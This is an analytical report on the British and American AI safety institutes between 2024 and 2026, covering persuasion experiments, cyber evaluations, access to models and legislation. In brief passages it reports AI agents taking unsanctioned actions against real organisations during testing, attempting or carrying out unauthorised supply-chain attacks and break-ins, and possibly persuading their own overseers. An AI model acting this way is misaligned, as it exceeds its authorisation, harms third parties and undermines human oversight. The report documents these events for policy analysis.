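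In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The researchers gave most groups incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. They also let the debaters choose the issues and paid them to prepare.

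| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

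The coaching tool let returning debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to rule out chance. The last row compares the debaters only with AI in the same experiment. By that comparison, AI led by 6.0 points before the coaching.

AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could provide. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did,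 and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among respondents from the first three experiments, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were paid to hold long text conversations with strangers, so the results do not show that AI would be more persuasive than a trusted friend or a canvasser on the doorstep.

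This is good evidence that the institute was still studying manipulation and damage to democracy, both of which the founding paper had listed under societal impacts. But persuasion fits the new name more easily than anything else on that list, because it has a connection to security that a test for unfair career advice lacks. The researchers warned that AI could help people run disinformation campaigns and scams, or help a misaligned system influence the humans who check it.

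### Cyber evaluations and access in 2026

The institute was much larger by then. Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026), a summary of an interview with the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, gave its size as roughly 100 technical experts and 200 staff in total. In 2026 the institute published a series of evaluations of how well new models could attack computer systems. It tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April and then OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. In July the institute and its American counterpart examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. On 28 September the institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on,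 more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

The institute's testing itself became a source of risk. The institute disclosed in an incident report that, during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack in that incident, and described how it was making its test environment more secure. Its founding paper, "Introducing the AI Safety Institute", had addressed what the institute should do if a company's model was dangerous, but had said much less about what it should do if its own tests went wrong.

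The institute's access to models remained fragile. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using the leading American models. On 12 October AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that the institute had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The government said this followed work with the developers and Washington, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In 2023 the institute needed only the companies' consent, but now a foreign government could also refuse access.

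### The search for legal powers

In November 2024 the institute welcomed the government's plan to put it on a statutory footing, which it called critical to obtaining "the power and independence" it needed. Two years later there was still no such law. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* pointed out that DSIT, the institute's original department, no longer existed by October 2026. The institute continued, but ministers still decided where it belonged and what it did.

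Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights set out to find what regulation might be needed to protect human rights as people develop and use AI, according to UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. At a hearing in February 2026, it examined whether existing regulators had the resources and powers to do this. At least 13 had some responsibility for AI, but none was dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. On 14 September, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks...*, the committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Its proposal could make a regulator clearly responsible for addressing discrimination by AI, a subject Kyle had removed from the institute's work.

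The government preferred to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords. Narayan promised in his October speech to "legislate wherever necessary" and to look at how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

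Ministers soon proposed a stronger measure. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a comment article of 24 October, describes a new government clause that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Lord Tarassenko had separately proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the institute. Either proposal might end the institute's reliance on voluntary access, but a British inspector could still find it hard to enforce a demand against a company with no staff or assets in Britain.

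These were still proposals when the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth* in November. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee found that the institute still depended on voluntary cooperation and listed the lack of legal powers to see models among ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards. The institute thus began December 2026 with no statute of its own and no power to demand access to models.

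The committee proposed that the institute keep the advisory role ministers had given it in 2023 and that a new body act as regulator. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could act on the institute's advice by pausing dangerous training, requiring independent checks of a company's safety claims or prohibiting a release.

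## The American mandate from 2024 to 2026

The American institute had a long list of tasks but no leaders until February 2024, when Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. Their experience suited the broad mandate in the White House fact sheet. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* describes Kelly as a driving force behind the domestic parts of Biden's executive order, including those on competition, privacy, workers and consumers. Tabassi had led the work on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which covers bias and privacy as well as security. The British taskforce, by contrast, had mostly recruited frontier AI researchers and taken advice from security officials.

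Kelly said her first priority would be the tasks Biden had given NIST in the order. The founding documents had not ranked the institute's tasks, and her choice favoured security, because NIST's main tasks under the order concerned generative AI, red-teaming and dangerous capabilities. The promise of guidance for regulators on discrimination came from the fact sheet, which set no deadline for it.

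### Money, members and a strategy

In December 2023 three Republicans and three Democrats on the House science committee wrote to NIST about its plans to pay outside organisations for AI safety research through the institute. They wanted NIST to award the money openly and to apply its usual scientific standards, because researchers still disagreed about what the field covered.

Congress then allowed the institute up to $10 million. The sum had not grown by November 2026, when the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The consortium gave the institute access to outside expertise, and its membership grew from about 200 organisations to more than 290, according to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute*. But members chose what they contributed, so the institute could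 not assign them the work it lacked the staff to do.

In May 2024 the institute published a strategy with goals that applied to almost any kind of harm. It would advance the science of AI safety, develop and spread good practice, and support other organisations in the field. A study of biased recruitment software could have served these goals just as well as a test of whether a model gives help with biological weapons. The strategy also included testing advanced models, which required the companies' cooperation.

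It obtained that cooperation in August 2024 from Anthropic and OpenAI, which agreed with NIST to give the institute access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover other frontier companies. The institute had the same difficulty as its British counterpart, with which it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The published results covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, but not discrimination.

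### How NIST divided the work on present harms

NIST had done much of its work on present harms before the institute existed, and other parts of the agency continued it. On 26 July 2024, the deadline in Biden's order, NIST published the generative AI companion to its Risk Management Framework. It covers 12 risks, including harmful bias, loss of privacy, false information and abusive content, as well as help with weapons.

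On the same day, the institute released its own draft on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. It focused mainly on weapons and cyberattacks, but also covered sexual images of children and of real people who had not consented. This was relevant to Harris's example of the woman threatened with fake photographs, but much less relevant to the lost healthcare plan and the wrongful imprisonment, in which nobody misused the system.

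The fact sheet had also promised work on watermarking and authentication. In November 2024, NIST finished a report on labelling and detecting AI-generated content, and the institute included the subject in the first meeting of a new international network of safety institutes. So the institute did some of the work on present harms that the White House had announced. It appears to have produced no guidance of its own on algorithmic discrimination that year, although it could refer regulators to what NIST had already written.

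This division of labour was sensible, because NIST's other staff knew more about fairness and privacy and the institute could hardly have duplicated their work on its budget. But it also made the institute easier to turn into a body for security testing, since an administration that wanted to do so would not have to stop much work on bias.

### The national security memorandum

Biden gave the institute its most detailed instructions on 24 October 2024 in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which he had called for in the executive order. He made the institute the government's main contact with AI companies for voluntary testing of frontier models, before and after release. Commerce was to build a lasting ability to lead unclassified pre-release tests covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons,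 and AI systems' ability to act autonomously.

Other agencies would handle the classified work. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects sensitive government networks, was to test how far models could help with cyberattacks. The Department of Energy would lead on nuclear risks. Each agency that tested AI systems had to send the institute its results within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. This allowed the institute to learn about dangers its own staff had not tested for.

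Biden gave the institute 180 days to:

- try to test at least two frontier models before their release
- issue guidance for developers on testing dual-use foundation models and managing their risks
- develop or recommend ways to measure general abilities that affect national security, including science, mathematics, programming and reasoning

The tests had to examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious actions autonomously, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. The British institute had a similar interest in whether people could use AI to build more powerful AI. If the American institute found that a model could seriously harm public safety, it would tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but Biden did not give it the power to delay a release. It also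 had to report to the president at least once a year on its findings and on how well its methods worked.

The memorandum's requirements on present harms were weaker. The voluntary tests were also to address privacy, discrimination, freedom of expression and other risks to people's rights, but only "as appropriate". The two tests with a deadline did not have to cover any of these. The guidance for developers had to cover societal risks, but the memorandum's examples were harassment and impersonation, which involve deliberate misuse.

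The memorandum's tests for discrimination also applied only to frontier models, while the fact sheet's promise on discrimination had applied to any kind of AI. Biden did not withdraw the older task, so the institute could still have written guidance on facial recognition. But such work had no deadline, and the president would not receive a report on it.

The national security memorandum unsurprisingly concentrates on weapons and cyberattacks. Biden had already made other departments responsible for addressing discrimination in hiring, housing and criminal justice, so the memorandum was not his whole policy on AI. It still mattered for the institute, because an organisation with little money will probably begin with the work it has to account for. The move towards security was therefore well under way before Trump returned to office.

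### Why the institute survived the revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This removed the basis for the order's instructions to NIST and for the requirement that companies report their tests to the Commerce Department. The institute remained because it rested on the general powers of NIST and the Commerce Department, not on the order.

The October 2024 memorandum was also a separate document. Its 180-day deadline fell on 22 April 2025, three months after Biden left office, so his successor's officials would decide how much of the remaining work to do. The institute's director, Kelly, left early in 2025.

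The institute could survive because there was no legal obstacle, but Trump's officials must also have wanted to keep it. They had some reason to, since companies already dealt with it and a government with little interest in algorithmic discrimination might still want to know whether a model could attack American networks. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie wrote that the institute's core mission survived because lawmakers in both parties, industry groups and the public supported it. His organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for AI safeguards and had an interest in stressing that support.

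### From the Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed in NIST. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research on commercial AI systems. Biden had used almost the same phrase in his October 2024 memorandum.

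The following table compares the tasks in the November 2023 announcements, the memorandum and Lutnick's statement:

| Subject | November 2023 | October 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Evaluate dangerous capabilities | Test for help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons | Evaluate "demonstrable risks", including the same three |
| Autonomous AI systems | Not named | Test for malicious autonomous behaviour | Not named |
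| Discrimination and privacy | Write guidance for regulators | Test frontier models "as appropriate" | Not named |
| Fake content | Help with watermarking and authentication | Write guidance on impersonation and harassment | Not named |
| Foreign AI systems | Not named | Not named | Assess their capabilities, security flaws and use for foreign influence |
| Other countries' rules | Not named | Not named | Oppose burdensome regulation of American technology |

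The work on weapons and cyberattacks survived most fully. Lutnick's statement also kept voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations and the writing of guidance. Its use of the word "demonstrable" suggests more interest in dangers that testers can already show than in speculative ones, though it did not explicitly exclude loss of control. The centre could have argued that an AI system attacking computers without instruction was a cybersecurity risk.

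The table shows a larger change for present harms. The centre's listed tasks no longer covered models that rank job applicants unfairly or facial recognition that can lead to wrongful imprisonment. Tasks concerning competition with other countries replaced them. American officials now wanted the centre to assess how capable foreign models were, check them for hidden dangers, and represent American companies abroad.

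Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had long been used "under the guise of national security", and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", CIO Dive reported. This describes the institute poorly, since it had no power to regulate and relied on companies to let it test their models. He may have meant AI policy under Biden more generally. Companies had been required to report their tests, but the Bureau of Industry and Security had been responsible for that requirement, and Trump had already revoked the order that created it.

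Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" because the centre was supposed to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators. The two aims are compatible if the standards remain voluntary, since a company can ignore a standard that gets in its way. The objection is stronger when a test finds a serious problem, because an official then has to choose between warning the public and protecting a company's product. Lutnick gave no rule for making that choice.

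MacKenzie's view that the core mission continued is accurate for security testing. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) likewise reported that the centre would keep developing guidance and testing systems, but with more attention to the potential of commercial AI. People who had supported the institute for its promised work on discrimination had little reason to share MacKenzie's satisfaction.

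### The AI Action Plan

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. The institute had been meant to put this framework into practice, but the instruction was to NIST as a whole, so it also affected the staff who had done most of the work on present harms.

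The instruction was narrower than a ban on work against discrimination. The framework's references to diversity and inclusion are mainly advice to organisations on who should take part in managing AI risks. Its advice on harmful bias is separate, and the White House did not ask NIST to remove it. An employer could still use the framework to check whether its hiring software rejected qualified women more often than qualified men. But NIST staff could reasonably conclude that work on fairness had lost political support, and might avoid it without a direct order.

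The instruction that NIST stop naming misinformation as a general risk conflicted more directly with the original mandate. Harris had presented false information as a threat to democracy, and the White House had promised that the institute would help people identify AI-generated content. The Action Plan still asked CAISI to examine Chinese models for political distortion, by studying whether they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions or censored their answers.

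NIST's other staff kept their own AI programme. *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a NIST fact sheet from the month of the renaming, described AI research in laboratories across the agency and listed CAISI and the consortium among its other major activities. NIST later said that it also produced voluntary guidance on trustworthy and responsible AI. Some of the broader work could therefore continue elsewhere in NIST, but companies seeking government tests of their frontier models dealt with CAISI.

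### What the centre did in 2026

By March 2026 the centre was describing its job mainly in terms of competition and adoption. In a presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's five focus areas:

- the spread and adoption of AI in the American economy
- international conditions that favour American AI
- strategic competition with China
- the secure deployment of American AI
- the protection of American AI from adversaries

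None of these areas explicitly covers testing whether a model is dangerous, though testers could fit such work under secure deployment. When the British taskforce became an institute, ministers moved work on AI adoption elsewhere, which removed a conflict of interest. The Americans created the same conflict by adding the promotion of AI to a body that had started as a tester.

The centre continued to publish evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. It also agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to support tests of AI products that federal agencies might buy. NIST announced a research agreement with OpenMined, one of the British taskforce's early partners.

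Its reports on other systems became harder to find. The Associated Press (AP) reported that Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The AP's claim that the centre had stopped publishing its research is too broad, because NIST posted an item on GLM-5.3 after its release on 14 August and the centre issued new guidance in the autumn. The complaint is more persuasive if it refers to the safety of leading American models, which most affected the American public and which the institute had been set up to test.

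The centre also had trouble keeping a director. Officials hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST then also served as acting director. OpenAI urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may have preferred a weak government tester to a regulator, but it was right that a body this size could do only a few thorough evaluations.

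### The order of June 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 made the government more interested in testing models before release. The company limited access because the model could find and exploit software weaknesses. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* reported that this had alarmed officials in Washington. An earlier draft of Trump's AI safety order would have given the government up to 90 days to review advanced models. Trump called off the signing in May because he feared that the order would weaken America's lead over China, and the final version reduced the period to 30 days.

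He signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. The procedure has several steps:

1. Officials develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks or other advanced cyber tasks.
2. They use it to set a threshold, and the director of the NSA determines which models are "covered frontier models".
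3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the text of the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which might include banks or electricity companies. NHPR described them as a period before public release, but the public release could come later, giving those partners time to repair their systems. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could follow the framework and allow a much shorter review.

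Participation is voluntary, and Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence or permit. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria covered too few models, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that the government had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The executive branch could evidently put more pressure on a company than the June order suggests, but that pressure did not come from CAISI's powers.

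The order does not name CAISI. It gives the main responsibility to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, is only one of several officials they must consult. Under Biden's memorandum, the institute had led the unclassified tests and collected the results of other agencies' tests. Under the June order, the NSA determines which models matter through a classified assessment.

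The category is also narrower than Biden's dual-use foundation model. It depends only on cyber capabilities, so a chatbot that could help a novice make a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good enough at cyber tasks. Bias, fraud and fake images are not considered either. CAISI could still look for biological dangers under its voluntary agreements, since nothing in the June order prevents it.

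In practice the centre was more involved than the text implies. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described the centre as having a role in the government's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment. That role depended on cooperation between departments, and the White House could change the role without amending the order.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

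On 29 September 2026 Trump signed another executive order, ordering agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its work still covered the same kind of system. According to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, the government kept the existing legal definition of AI for the time being, and Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new one to Congress. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still describes the centre as industry's main point of contact for testing, now of "commercial SI systems".

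Trump also reached a voluntary accord with leading AI companies that day, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The companies promised to work with independent auditors who would assess whether the companies' systems worked as intended. They also promised to try to prevent their tools from accessing computers in unintended ways, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported.

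The accord apparently gave CAISSI no new task, and by early November the government had not said how it would monitor the companies. An auditor can see more of a company's internal controls than a tester who receives only the finished model. But the companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. The Associated Press saw the same weakness in the evaluation firms that Anthropic and OpenAI were promoting. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing had if companies were also being encouraged to assess themselves or hire others to do it. The British taskforce's objection to companies marking their own homework still applies when they pay someone else to mark it.

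On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other members were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. They would report to Trump and his chief of staff. No member came from the Commerce Department or NIST. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) said the group had 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend federal action, so its findings were due in early 2027.

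The Force did not formally replace the centre, but the White House was already taking more control of it. Reuters, citing a report by The Information, said that around April Lutnick had invited Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. Three senior officials at the centre were now to move to the White House and report to the two men. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, wrote that staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

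Some critics feared that political appointees might change or suppress findings that embarrassed the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and money. Hogarth's taskforce had benefited from being similarly close to the British prime minister in 2023. The arrangement is riskier for a tester that has stopped publishing some of its results, because outsiders cannot compare what it found with what officials say it found. The centre had never had the legal independence to prevent such a move.

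Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy organisation, objected to the emphasis on national security. He thought the appointments to the Force showed officials treating model safety as a matter for secrecy and presidential discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The Force did include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, and this weakens his argument a little. But CAISSI's own tasks did not clearly cover harms to consumers, privacy or civil rights.

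The centre continued to write voluntary guidance. In October, with the NSA and CISA, it published practices for dealing with AI agents that bypass their operators' controls. Members of the consortium commented on a draft, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, so the consortium, which was part of the 2023 plan, had survived under another name. On 24 November the centre asked for public comments by 22 February on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something, and testers measure it to judge whether a chatbot would help a novice make a weapon.

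Congress could still give the government stronger powers. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Representative Lori Trahan was revising a bill on frontier AI that would require more reporting of safety incidents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that her new version would also require companies to disclose and audit work in which AI systems help build their successors. A separate proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. The new Congress would not meet until January. CAISSI entered December with voluntary agreements, an acting director and senior staff who answered to the White House.
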